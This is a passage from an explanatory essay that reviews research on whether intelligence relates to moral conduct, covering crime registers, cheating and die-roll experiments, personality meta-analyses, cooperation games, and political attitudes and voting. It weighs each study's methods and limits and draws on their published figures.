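The link between test scores and convictions that remains when brothers are compared is not necessarily an effect of intelligence, since some of the genes that differ between brothers may influence both test scores and self-control. A study of over a million Swedish men gives this some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* reports that sons of convicted fathers scored lower than other sons, and that the researchers attributed the difference to genes that father and son share. The father's behaviour did not seem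 to be the direct cause.

The sibling results are therefore consistent with an effect of intelligence but don't prove one. Örebro University goes further, advising that strengthening children's cognitive abilities early can reduce the risk of crime. Oskarsson's study found only that brothers with higher scores had fewer convictions. It didn't test whether training to raise children's abilities would also reduce convictions.

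### Are intelligent offenders caught less often?

A conviction requires someone to report the crime, the police to find the offender and a court to find him guilty. Intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding each of these. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning. Sweden doesn't allow plea bargaining, so capable defendants there at least can't bargain for a milder charge.

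The recorded rate of an offence is roughly the rate at which people commit it multiplied by their chance of being caught and convicted. Men in band 3 had 4.6 times as many violent convictions as men in band 7. If bias explained the whole gap, the lower-scoring men would have had to be 4.6 times as likely to be convicted for each offence. If they were twice as likely, they would still have offended 2.3 times as often.

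Galloway and Pudney report that Moffitt and Silva tested in 1988 whether less intelligent offenders are simply more likely to be caught. They used a New Zealand survey that had asked young people about their own offences, and compared those whom the police had caught with those who admitted to similar behaviour but had escaped notice. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower than young people who weren't delinquent. Other surveys that rely on self-reports also find more offending among people with lower scores. Self-reports can mislead too, because an intelligent offender may see good reason not to confess to a researcher. But official records and self-reports are prone to different errors and both show the association, so a large part of it is probably real, at least for the kinds of offence that young people commit.

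If intelligent people know that they are hard to catch, crime should tempt them more. When Galloway and Pudney add this to their model, the difference in actual offending between more and less intelligent people shrinks and could even reverse. They still conclude that unequal detection is unlikely to explain the whole Norwegian pattern.

### Fraud and other white-collar crime

The Nordic studies are much less informative about white-collar crime. Frisell and colleagues counted only violence. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few to analyse. The Finnish records stop at age 21, when few men have had a job in which they could falsify accounts or embezzle much money. Oskarsson's team grouped all non-violent offences together, so any fraud is mixed in with offences such as theft and drug crimes.

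If researchers studied fraud separately, they would probably find that convicted fraudsters score higher than convicted burglars. But positions of trust tend to go to able people, as Nazi ministries did, so this wouldn't show that intelligence makes people dishonest. A better test would be to compare people with the same access to money, such as accountants in similar firms, and see whether those with higher scores steal more or less. Undetected crime would be a bigger problem here than in studies of violence, because the victim of a well-hidden fraud may never know it happened.

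### Offending at very high IQs

In Finland, the decline in offending levelled off among the highest scorers and may have reversed slightly. The lowest scorers also offended a little less than those just above them, which Thompson suggests may be because carers supervise some of them. Both departures from the general trend are small. In the larger Swedish study, violent crime kept falling as scores rose, even among the highest scorers.

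The criminologist J. C. Oleson has made the strongest claim for a reversal. In 1997 he collected postal questionnaires from 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7, and he later interviewed 44 of them, according to his slides on the project (Oleson (2016), in *Criminal genius*). The questionnaire asked whether people had ever committed any of 72 offences, and the high-IQ group admitted to more crime than 756 controls. In their paper on violence, Oleson and Chappell report higher rates for this group across eight items, including robbery, serious assault, kidnapping and homicide. One of the eight is attempted suicide, which is not evidence of a willingness to hurt others.

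Oleson's comparison is hard to trust because of how he found his subjects. Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* reports that most came from a single society for people with very high IQs, and the rest from elite universities and a small group of prisoners. People who choose to take an IQ test and socialise on the basis of the result may differ from others with the same score. People who had broken the law may also have been keener to return a questionnaire about crime. Choosing some subjects from prison also raises the group's crime rate, although there were only a few of them.

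The controls are a problem too. Oleson surveyed them in 2004, seven years after the high-IQ group, and their average IQ was 115.4. The study therefore compares very high scorers with moderately high scorers, and has no bearing on the difference between IQs of 85 and 115.

Still, the register studies don't refute Oleson. The top band on the Nordic scale starts at an IQ of about 126 and contains about 4% of men. Fewer than 2 in 100 of those men would have an IQ of 149 or more. If they committed crimes at several times the rate of the other men in the band, the band's average would barely change. Nobody has yet tested the idea on a representative sample of people with such scores.

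### Convictions as a measure of character

A conviction for assault or robbery is good evidence that a man hurt or threatened someone, and these crimes are strongly linked to test scores. To that extent, the registers measure something moral. Other offences are weaker evidence of a man's morals. The researchers' "any crime" category includes speeding in a boat, and between 22% and 25% of the Norwegian men had been charged with something by age 23, often involving alcohol or drugs.

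A clean record is much weaker evidence about character than a conviction is. More than nine in ten of the Swedish full brothers had no violent conviction, and the register can't be used to separate the kind ones from the cruel ones. It doesn't record lying to friends, neglecting children or cheating a business partner within the law. Convictions also depend on what the law forbids. Courts in Nazi Germany convicted people for resisting the regime, so a register from those years would list many resisters as criminals, while officials who organised deportations kept clean records.

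Even where the law is decent, people obey it for different reasons. The able teenager in Galloway and Pudney's model stays honest because he would lose a good career if he were convicted. If the model is right about some real men, they have clean records because they had too much to lose, and they might break the law if they were sure of getting away with it.

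## Honesty, generosity and cooperation in experiments

Experiments can help separate honest people from those who only fear getting caught, because the researcher controls the temptation. Participants get a chance to cheat, apparently in secret, or to share money with a stranger, and the researcher compares their behaviour with their test scores.

### Chances to cheat for 10,000 children

In the 1920s two American researchers, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one method, the researchers secretly copied children's test answers, then returned the papers with a key and asked the children to mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, children had to write in small circles with their eyes shut. Hardly anyone can do this well without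 looking, so a very good result meant the child had peeped. Other tests took place at home, at parties and in athletic contests, and some gave children a chance to pocket coins.

Hartshorne and May found that brighter children cheated less. *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2016), citing a 1964 article, gives their correlation between intelligence and deception as −0.50 to −0.60. This is much stronger than the link between test scores and violent convictions in Sweden. But it is for a theoretical combination of all the deception tests, and a child's behaviour in any one test was harder to predict.

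The tests correlated weakly with one another, at about 0.23 on average. A child who copied answers in class might leave the coins alone. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends largely on the situation. Philosophers still use their study to argue that behaviour depends more on the situation than on character, and *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* lists it among the four main studies behind that argument.

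A correlation of 0.23 leaves more room for character than it may seem to. If *k* tests correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of a child's average result is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.23, nine tests give a reliability of 0.73, so a child's average over many temptations can be fairly stable even though behaviour in one temptation poorly predicts behaviour in the next. The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the tests in 1963 and found a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

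The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how well intelligence predicts behaviour on one occasion. Suppose intelligence correlates at −0.55 with the general tendency to cheat and has no other link to cheating. Its correlation with cheating on a single test would then be −0.55 × √0.23, or about −0.26. Of two children picked at random, the brighter would have the weaker tendency to cheat 69% of the time, but would behave more honestly on a single test only 58% of the time.

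Even this may exaggerate the link between intelligence and character. When children mark their own work, those who already have the right answers have nothing to change, so weak pupils are more tempted to cheat than strong ones. Children from better-off homes also cheated less, which makes family background a possible confounder. Hartshorne and May also developed written tests of moral knowledge, described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, but these do not help, because a clever child could do well on such a test and still cheat when given an answer key.

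Studies of older students have the same problem. *The Link Between Cognitive Ability and Scholastic Cheating* (Paulhus and Dubois, 2015) pooled the research and found that less able students cheat more. Since they also have more to gain from cheating in an exam, we can't tell how much of the correlation reflects differences in honesty.

### Rolling a die in private

Rolling a die avoids this problem, because ability doesn't help anyone roll a six. Ruffle and Tobol had 427 Israeli soldiers each roll a die in private and report the result to a coordinator. Each point reported let the soldier leave half an hour earlier on Thursday, so a six meant leaving three hours early. Honest reports should average about 3.5, with each number coming up about a sixth of the time.

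The soldiers' reports averaged 3.87, above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so some soldiers lied, though most didn't claim the maximum. Soldiers who scored below 52 on the army's entrance assessment, which runs from 41 to 56, reported an average of 4.21. Those who scored 52 or more, the level required for officer training, averaged 3.5. Each extra point on the assessment went with a report 0.13 lower on average. Given the spread of scores and reports, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.20.

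Luck accounts for much of the variation in the reports, so the assessment probably correlates more strongly with honesty than with the reports. Luck also makes the experiment useless for judging individuals, since a soldier who reports a five may well have rolled a five.

For men, psychological and aptitude tests make up half of the army's assessment, an interview a third, and school background the rest, so it isn't purely an IQ test. Both the tests and the interview are also partly meant to detect dishonesty. Soldiers with high scores might also have had more to lose from a reputation for lying, or have felt more grateful to the army. To check these explanations, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with 156 people at a Jerusalem shopping mall who had all finished their military service, paying them 10 shekels (then under $3) for every point. The participants also took a 12-question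 version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns.

| Correct answers on the Raven test | People | Average report | Share who reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40 | 4.98 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 28 | 4.50 | 21.4% |
| 11 | 43 | 3.65 | 11.6% |
| 12 | 45 | 3.78 | 11.1% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | | 3.50 | 16.7% |

In the lowest-scoring group, 19 of the 40 people claimed to have rolled a six, when about seven sixes would be expected by chance. Roughly a dozen must have invented their sixes, and others may have lied by smaller amounts. People with 11 or 12 correct answers reported rolls close to those expected from honest people.

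The results were similar for the cognitive reflection test, three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Of the people who got all three wrong, 41.5% reported a six, compared with 7.7% of those who got all three right. Income, education and parents' education didn't explain the pattern.

Ruffle and Tobol suggest that more intelligent people think further ahead. The reward for lying is obvious, but it takes a moment's thought to see the drawbacks, such as feeling like a cheat or getting caught. More intelligent people may also be quicker to realise that their honesty is being tested. If so, some of them were honest because they suspected that someone might be watching.

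Other experiments had different results. Ruffle and Tobol cite one by Gino and Ariely, who found no significant link between cheating and scores on either a vocabulary test or the reflection test. In another, by Fosgaard and colleagues, people who did better on the reflection test were *more* likely to cheat. That experiment dealt partly with whether people notice that they can cheat, and abler people are probably more likely to notice. Ruffle and Tobol accept that their result could reverse where the gains from lying are hidden and the costs are obvious. Able people also tend to reach positions where they have more to gain from cheating, so a die roll in a mall is weak evidence about how an able accountant or minister will behave.

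### Personality questionnaires

Personality researchers have much larger samples, but most of their data come from people describing themselves. The most common model, the Big Five, has five broad traits. One is agreeableness, which covers kindness, trust and cooperativeness. A newer model, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait called honesty-humility, meaning sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed.

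Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled 272 studies of how such traits relate to intelligence:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness** | 0.00 | 109,984 |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | −0.05 | 28,635 |
| Trust | 0.04 | 28,635 |
| **Honesty-humility** | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| Sincerity | 0.00 | 29,846 |
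| Fairness | 0.01 | 29,846 |
| Greed avoidance | 0.06 | 29,846 |

With samples this large, the true average correlations for the two broad traits must be very close to zero. The 95% interval for honesty-humility runs from −0.01 to 0.04. A correlation of 0.02 means that the more intelligent of two random people describes themselves as more honest and humble about 51% of the time. By comparison, openness to experience, which covers curiosity and imagination, correlates with intelligence at 0.17. Anglim and colleagues also found little evidence of curved relationships between intelligence and the personality traits, such as a trait that rises up to average intelligence and then falls.

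Individual samples vary more, and the correlation can be positive or negative. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, found a correlation of 0.12 between IQ and agreeableness in 493 people. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports −0.24, but the agreeableness factor in that study also reflected low hostility and paranoia.

Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability*, assembled an even larger collection, with 1,235 studies and more than two million people according to Stewart-Williams. They found that agreeableness is less strongly related to cognitive ability than some other traits are. They also found that people with higher ability tend to be more compassionate but less polite, according to a news report on Nordot. Compassion and politeness are both parts of agreeableness, so if this is right,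 the zero correlation for agreeableness could be the result of two small correlations that cancel out.

But the evidence for this split isn't consistent. On a questionnaire that measures the two parts separately, Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 for compassion in about 3,000 people, and a statistically insignificant *positive* correlation of 0.03 for politeness. On another questionnaire, compassion correlated at only 0.01. Altruism, which sounds much like compassion, had a slightly negative correlation in a far larger sample. Correlations this small may depend mainly on how the questions are worded.

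Researchers have also studied the "dark triad" of narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Low honesty-humility is the core of what the three have in common, according to *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies. It found no meaningful correlation between intelligence and any of the three, even though manipulating people successfully would seem to require intelligence. Only the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy correlated with intelligence, and that correlation was small and negative. This fits the Nordic finding that men with lower intelligence scores have more convictions for violence.

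More intelligent people were more honest in the die-roll experiments and in Hartshorne and May's tests, but not in the questionnaires. This may be because questionnaires are bad at measuring honesty. Ruffle and Tobol asked the people at the mall several questions about how truthful they were, and none of the answers predicted what they reported for the die. Almost a fifth of them contradicted themselves when asked a similar question later. Dishonest people can lie about being honest, and thoughtful people may remember more of their own lies. Questions about specific acts seem to work better. In a study by Hugh-Jones, which Ruffle and Tobol cite, people who admitted to things like dodging fares also cheated more in two experiments.

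The other explanation is that the questionnaires are roughly right and the experiments measure more than honesty. If more intelligent people are just better at seeing the downsides of cheating, they could behave more honestly without caring more about honesty. Researchers can test this with games played for money.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

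| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **First player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the players meet only once, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (50 rather than 48 if the other cooperates, and 25 rather than 12 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 25 each, whereas they would get 48 each if both cooperated.

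Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes this. In the main version of the experiment, each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect a total of 4 × 48 = 192. If you defect at once, you get 50 in the first round but only 25 in each of the remaining three or so, for a total of about 125.

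The researchers gave participants a Raven test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how the groups were chosen. Participants played only with others in their own group. When one repeated game ended, each player got a new partner and started another.

At first, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates. As players gained experience, cooperation rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. Since mutual cooperation pays 48 a round and mutual defection 25, the higher-scoring players also earned more money.

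The gap grew out of small differences in how often players responded to a partner's cooperation by cooperating themselves. Such differences add up quickly. Imagine two partners who have both just cooperated, and who each have a 95% chance of doing so again in every round where neither has yet defected. The chance that they both cooperate for three more rounds is 0.95⁶, or 74%. If each has an 85% chance instead, it drops to 38%. One defection can then lead the partner to retaliate and end the cooperation. (The percentages are invented, but they show why a modest difference between individuals can become a large one between groups.)

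Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), which pooled prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the main American college admission test. But universities with high SAT scores also differ from others in wealth and in how well students know one another. Proto and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because all players came from similar backgrounds and faced the same rules.

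### Kindness or foresight

Several details of the prisoner's dilemma experiment suggest that the higher-scoring players cooperated because they saw that it would earn them more. They began by cooperating at about the same rate as the other players, whereas kinder players should have cooperated more from the start. Their advantage also disappeared in a version with a lower chance of another round, which makes sense if they were weighing future earnings. If the chance of another round is 50%, for example, a game lasts two rounds on average, and always cooperating brings 96 instead of 75. That is a gain of 21, compared with 67 in the main version.

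Proto and colleagues also tried other games and found that intelligence had a strong effect mainly when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. When they grouped people by agreeableness instead of Raven score, the more agreeable groups cooperated more, but only for a while. Keeping cooperation going seems to have depended more on consistent strategy than on good intentions.

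Foresight can't explain everything, though, because being generous to a stranger in a game played only once brings no later reward. Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied such a game with about a thousand trainee truck drivers. One player decided whether to send money to another, who then decided how much to send back. Trainees with higher test scores returned more to someone who had sent money and less to someone who hadn't. They were also better at predicting what others would do.

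A purely selfish second player would have sent nothing back in either case. The abler trainees gave up more money than others did to repay a stranger who had trusted them, so they weren't merely better at maximising their own earnings. But they were harder on people who hadn't trusted them. This looks more like a stronger sense of reciprocity, or a better grasp of what the other person had done, than greater kindness to everyone.

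The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one person gets some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say, so the giver doesn't have to predict a response or fear retaliation. Chen, Chiu, Smith and Yamada (2013), in *Too smart to be selfish?*, compared students' choices in this game with their academic records. Students with higher scores on the mathematics part of the SAT gave more, but those with higher university grades gave less. On a second measure of generosity, which used a series of smaller decisions, students with higher grades were more generous. Grades partly reflect effort and ambition as well as ability, which may explain why they gave different results from SAT scores. Results like these don't support a general claim that able people are more or less generous than others.

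There is much stronger evidence that intelligence helps people see when honesty and cooperation are in their interest than that it makes them care about others. Self-interest and concern for others are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because most people deal repeatedly with the same colleagues, customers and neighbours, which gives even selfish people a reason to be honest and cooperate.

Foresight and concern for others can lead to different behaviour when one person has power over another. A prison governor's position is closer to the dictator game than to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the prisoners can do little to reward or punish him. If he treats them decently only when it benefits him, greater intelligence will make him better at working out when he can treat them badly without harming himself.

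## Intelligence, political attitudes and voting

Voters help decide how a country treats its prisoners, immigrants and poor. In Western countries, where most of the research comes from, people with higher intelligence scores tend to hold more liberal social views and are more likely to vote. They don't lean clearly to either side on taxes and welfare.

### The 1970 British cohort

The 1970 British Cohort Study follows people born in Great Britain during one week in April 1970. At age 10 they took four short tests at school, in which they defined words, found words that belonged together, repeated digits and completed patterns. Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale combined the results into a score for general intelligence and compared it with the participants' politics in their thirties. This design is stronger than testing adults because a university degree can't have affected a score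 from age 10.

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008) compared 7,070 people's intelligence test scores at age 10 with their answers to a questionnaire at age 30. The questions covered race, working mothers, law and authority, and trust in politics. They included whether people would mind a family of a different race moving in next door and whether schools should teach obedience to authority. People who had scored higher as children tended to give more liberal and more trusting answers.

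Each extra SD of childhood intelligence was associated with a rise of about 0.45 SD in the general liberal tendency underlying the four groups of answers. The figure was almost the same for men and women, and it is adjusted for the parents' occupation and the person's own qualifications and job. Education accounted for a small additional part of the link, and occupation for none.

Like Hartshorne and May's high figure for cheating, the 0.45 is for a theoretical combination. Any single attitude was much harder to predict. The four groups of answers correlated with one another at only 0.06 to 0.27, so someone with liberal views on race could easily have conservative views on working mothers.

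At age 34, 6,352 members of the cohort said whether they had voted in the 2001 general election, and for which party. *Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) reports that voters had averaged 104.0 on the tests at age 10 and non-voters 99.7. The table shows how much the odds of various political acts rose with each extra standard deviation of childhood intelligence.

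| Outcome | Change in odds per SD | After adjusting for occupational class |
|---|---|---|
| Voted in 2001 | +38% | +26% |
| Fairly or very interested in politics | +58% | +43% |
| Signed a petition in the past year | +33% | +31% |
| Went to a political meeting or rally | +40% | +28% |
| Took part in a demonstration | +65% | +55% |
| Voted Liberal Democrat rather than Labour | +47% | +41% |
| Voted Green rather than Labour | +49% | +27% (not significant) |
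| Voted Conservative rather than Labour | +5% (not significant) | 0% |

The odds of voting are the chance that a person votes divided by the chance that they don't. The paper describes the first figure as a 38% increase in the prevalence of voting, which overstates the difference. About 64% of the sample voted, so the odds were 1.8 to 1. Raising those odds by 38% brings turnout to about 71%, an increase of seven percentage points. By the same calculation, roughly 55% of people with a childhood IQ of 85 voted, compared with 70% of those with an IQ of 115.

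The voting paper adjusted for occupation but not for education, which political scientists usually treat as a main cause of turnout. Deary and colleagues partly address this by using tests that the children took at age 5, before formal schooling. Each SD increase in these scores was also associated with 23% higher odds of voting. But children who score higher at age 5 may go on to get more schooling, which may make them more likely to vote.

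Other researchers have compared ability and education directly, with conflicting results. *Political Interest, Cognitive Ability and Personality* (Denny and Doyle, 2008) examined turnout in 1997 among people born in Britain in 1958. According to Deary and colleagues, Denny and Doyle found that ability at age 11 mattered much more than education. Robert Hauser had concluded from three American datasets that researchers lose little by ignoring ability. Denny and Doyle objected that two of his datasets had inadequate ability tests, and that participants in all three took the tests at the end of high school or later, when schooling could already have affected their scores.

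### Which parties did the high scorers choose?

In Britain, Liberal Democrat and Green voters had the highest average childhood scores, at about 108. Conservative voters averaged 103.7 and Labour voters 103.0, so the averages didn't follow the parties' order from left to right. A randomly chosen Conservative voter would outscore a randomly chosen Labour voter about 51% of the time, and a Liberal Democrat would outscore a Labour voter about 60% of the time. The Liberal Democrats were then a centrist party with liberal social views, which fits the results on attitudes.

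Occupation accounted for much of the Green result but little of the Liberal Democrat one. The smallest parties had too few voters in the sample for reliable estimates. For the far-right British National Party, the paper lists 69 voters in one table and 27 in another.

These are also the choices of one generation in one election. By 2001 Labour had moved towards the centre and was in government, so voting for it no longer meant what it had twenty years earlier.

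### Social and economic conservatism

Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues pooled 67 studies with 84,017 people in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (2015). They found an average correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes. The average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice was −0.19, from 23 studies with 27,011 people.

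The result depended heavily on which attitude the researchers measured. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, quote separate correlations of −0.30 for authoritarianism, −0.28 for ethnocentrism (hostility to other ethnic groups in general) and −0.13 for conservatism. Authoritarianism here means submitting to authority, following convention and being aggressive towards people who don't. Even with a correlation of −0.30, about a quarter of people with an IQ of 130 would be more authoritarian than average, so the high IQ scores of the Nuremberg defendants are not very surprising.

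The blog Nintil accepts the correlation in the meta-analysis but objects to the label "conservatism", arguing that the scales mostly measure *social* conservatism and have little to do with what conservative thinkers mean by the word.

Social conservatism concerns attitudes to authority, tradition, crime and immigration. Economic conservatism means wanting lower taxes, less redistribution and less regulation. A person who wants to legalise marijuana and cut welfare is socially liberal and economically conservative, but a single left-right scale would put them somewhere in the middle.

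The correlation between intelligence and economic conservatism is close to zero and may even be positive. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jedinger and Burger found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about economics, with a correlation of 0.07 according to Edwards and colleagues. In a random pair, the more intelligent person would be the more economically conservative one about 52% of the time. The general claim that "conservatives are less intelligent" is therefore wrong about economic conservatives and exaggerated for many social conservatives.

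### Comparing siblings

Parents who keep many books at home and express liberal opinions might give their children both higher test scores and more liberal views. To check this, Edwards and colleagues compared siblings in Minnesota. The siblings took a Wechsler IQ test at about age 15 and answered questions about politics between 2017 and 2023, at about age 32.

The study had complete data on 213 pairs of siblings. Both siblings were adopted in 96 pairs, and one was adopted in another 35. Most of the adoptees came from South Korea and had joined their families before age two.

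Across the whole sample, each extra SD of IQ was associated with views 0.35 SD further left on a combination of four scales covering authoritarianism, equality, social liberalism and economics. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26 SD. It was clearest for authoritarianism (−0.35) and social liberalism (0.28), and both differences remained after adjustment for income and education. Siblings' shared home therefore can't explain most of the link, although with so few pairs, the true sibling difference on the combined scale could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.47 SD.

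To remove the influences that siblings don't share, the researchers also used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many small DNA differences. Chance determines which of a parent's genes a child inherits, so the family's wealth, neighbourhood and opinions can't influence whether the child's polygenic score is above or below the parents' average.

The genetic lottery can then stand in for an experiment that raises some people's intelligence at random. Suppose that each SD of the polygenic score raises IQ by 0.3 SD and moves political views 0.15 SD to the left. If the genes affect politics only through intelligence, each SD of IQ must move political views 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 SD to the left. The actual estimate, after adjusting for the parents' polygenic scores, was 0.54 SD.

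This estimate is probably too high. If the true effect were 0.30, the study would have had only a 40% chance of detecting it, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. When the researchers also adjusted for education and income, the estimate fell to 0.38 and was no longer significant.

A more basic problem is that the genes linked to intelligence may also affect politics in other ways. Some may make people more open to new ideas, whatever their intelligence. Intelligent people may also tend to have children with liberal people, so that their children inherit genes linked to both traits. A polygenic score for intelligence would then partly predict liberalism for reasons other than intelligence. Edwards and colleagues call their results possibly the strongest causal evidence so far. This is fair, but the results are much stronger evidence against the family home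 as the explanation than they are evidence that intelligence itself changes people's views.

### Class, country and decade

Edwards and colleagues also found that people with higher IQs were less economically conservative, the opposite of the small tendency in Jedinger and Burger's meta-analysis. They suggest that the relationship has changed over time. As cultural disputes came to dominate politics, intelligent people who had moved left on social issues may have adopted the left's economic views as well. People do sometimes adopt their party's economic positions. Support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37% before President Nixon introduced them to 82% afterwards.

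Class background may also help explain the mixed results on economics, according to the Swedish political scientist Rafael Ahlskog. Petrova (2026) describes his study of fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958 in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*. On average, a higher polygenic score for cognitive performance made no difference to a twin's economic views. But in poorer families, the twin with the higher score tended to favour more redistribution, while in affluent families the twin with the higher score tended to favour less.

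Ahlskog suggests that more intelligent people are better at working out which policies benefit their class. On social questions, where class interest matters less, higher scores were associated with less conservative views in both rich and poor families. The twins grew up in a country where class dominated politics, so the result for economic views may not hold elsewhere.

Theodor Adorno and his colleagues reported a link between lower ability and prejudice in 1950 in *The Authoritarian Personality*, a book on the psychology of fascism. But the strength of the link varies a great deal. In the two meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies, such as their populations and questions, rather than from chance.

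The cohort, sibling and twin studies come from Britain, the United States and Sweden, so they can't show what happens in countries such as Indonesia or Nigeria. Onraet and colleagues cite a cross-country comparison in which people in more conservative countries scored lower on average. But countries also differ in wealth and schooling, and a pattern across national averages needn't hold among people within a country.

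### Which groups do people dislike?

Most research on intelligence and prejudice has measured attitudes towards ethnic minorities or gay people. For instance, Hodson and Busseri (2012) found in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* that people with lower childhood intelligence scores expressed more racism as adults. They proposed that lower ability leads people towards right-wing ideology and reduces their contact with other groups, and that both increase prejudice.

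The British part of this research adds less independent support than it may seem. Schoon (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, had already studied social attitudes among 8,804 people from the 1958 cohort and 7,070 from the 1970 cohort. The total, 15,874, is exactly the number of people in Hodson and Busseri's British analysis, which almost certainly used the same people. The 1970 cohort also answered the questions about race and authority at the same time, so its data can't show whether ideology leads to prejudice or the other way round.

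In 2016 the psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford used a survey of nearly 6,000 Americans to study attitudes towards a wider range of groups. People with lower cognitive ability were more negative about groups seen as liberal or unconventional, and about groups that people don't choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher ability were more negative about groups seen as conservative and conventional, and about groups that people join by choice, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, the two sets were about equally biased.

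This undermines the claim that intelligent people are less prejudiced in general, but it doesn't make the two kinds of prejudice morally equal. Many people would say it is worse to dislike someone for their ethnicity than for their beliefs, because a belief can be mistaken or harmful and a person can give it up.

### Explanations for the link

Perhaps more intelligent people reason better about social questions. Judging people and policies case by case takes mental effort, while traditions and stereotypes offer ready-made answers. Onraet and colleagues cite experiments in which people expressed more conservative views when they were drunk, hurried or busy with another task. The results from childhood tests and siblings also fit this explanation. But the experiments show temporary changes in people's answers, which may have little to do with lasting differences between people.

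Better reasoning doesn't have to lead everyone to the same conclusion. If Ahlskog is right, it led the more intelligent Swedish twins to opposite economic views depending on how rich their parents were. Intelligent people can also use their reasoning skill to defend what their side already believes.

More intelligent people may instead be quicker to learn which opinions educated people respect. They read more, stay in education longer and tend to mix with others who do the same. Dolan (2024), on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports a study in which verbal intelligence predicted voting and political ideology about twice as strongly as non-verbal intelligence did. Onraet and colleagues cite another study in which verbal ability at age 12 or 13 predicted authoritarianism five years later, but numerical ability did not. We would expect these results if people learn their politics from books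 and conversation.

The evidence for social learning has gaps, however. Onraet and colleagues found no significant difference between types of ability when they pooled the research. In the 1970 cohort, qualifications explained only a small part of the link with attitudes. In the study Dolan describes, the verbal advantage remained after adjustment for education and family upbringing. Qualifications are a crude measure of what people read and whom they talk to, so these adjustments don't rule out social learning. Verbal ability may also simply help people follow political arguments, which consist mostly of words.

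Finally, the questionnaires may create part of the link. Brandt and Crawford's results show how much the link can depend on which groups the questions mention. More intelligent people may also be better at guessing which answers the researchers approve of, as Deary and colleagues acknowledge. The intelligence tests could also be biased if right-wing people don't try as hard on them, but the evidence for this is mixed, and it is hard to see how it would apply to ten-year-olds.

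Biased questions probably explain more of the prejudice results than of the voting results. All three explanations may be partly true, but nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

### Political views and moral character

A person's political views are not a measure of their moral worth. Honest and generous people disagree about taxes, prisons and immigration, and a person with tolerant opinions can still cheat a business partner. The title *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* implies that liberal answers are better, but some of the study's questions aren't really moral ones. One was whether young children suffer if their mother works. That is largely a question of fact, and someone who says yes may be mistaken but no less decent.

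Research on moral foundations is also evidence against treating liberal views as a sign of greater moral concern. In moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose that moral intuitions rest on a few basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to give weight to all of these concerns.

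Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates recently found that people with higher cognitive ability tend to endorse moral foundations less strongly, not only the ones that conservatives favour but also care. This counts against the idea that intelligence makes people liberal by making them more compassionate. It doesn't mean that more intelligent people behave worse. They may rely more on reasoning than on intuition, or just be slower to agree strongly with general statements.

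The fact that intelligent people hold a view is poor evidence that it is right. Edwards told PsyPost that "many smart people have believed ideas that are downright stupid". His study measured what intelligent people in Minnesota believed around 2020. As Deary and colleagues suggest, researchers would have to observe how people behave to find out whether more intelligent people also treat others more fairly.

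## Whether able people judge political evidence more fairly

Reasoning skill could help people understand and accept facts that are awkward for their own political side, or it could help them find excuses to dismiss those facts. The best-known experiment suggested that political division is greatest among people who are good with numbers, but most attempts to replicate this result have failed.

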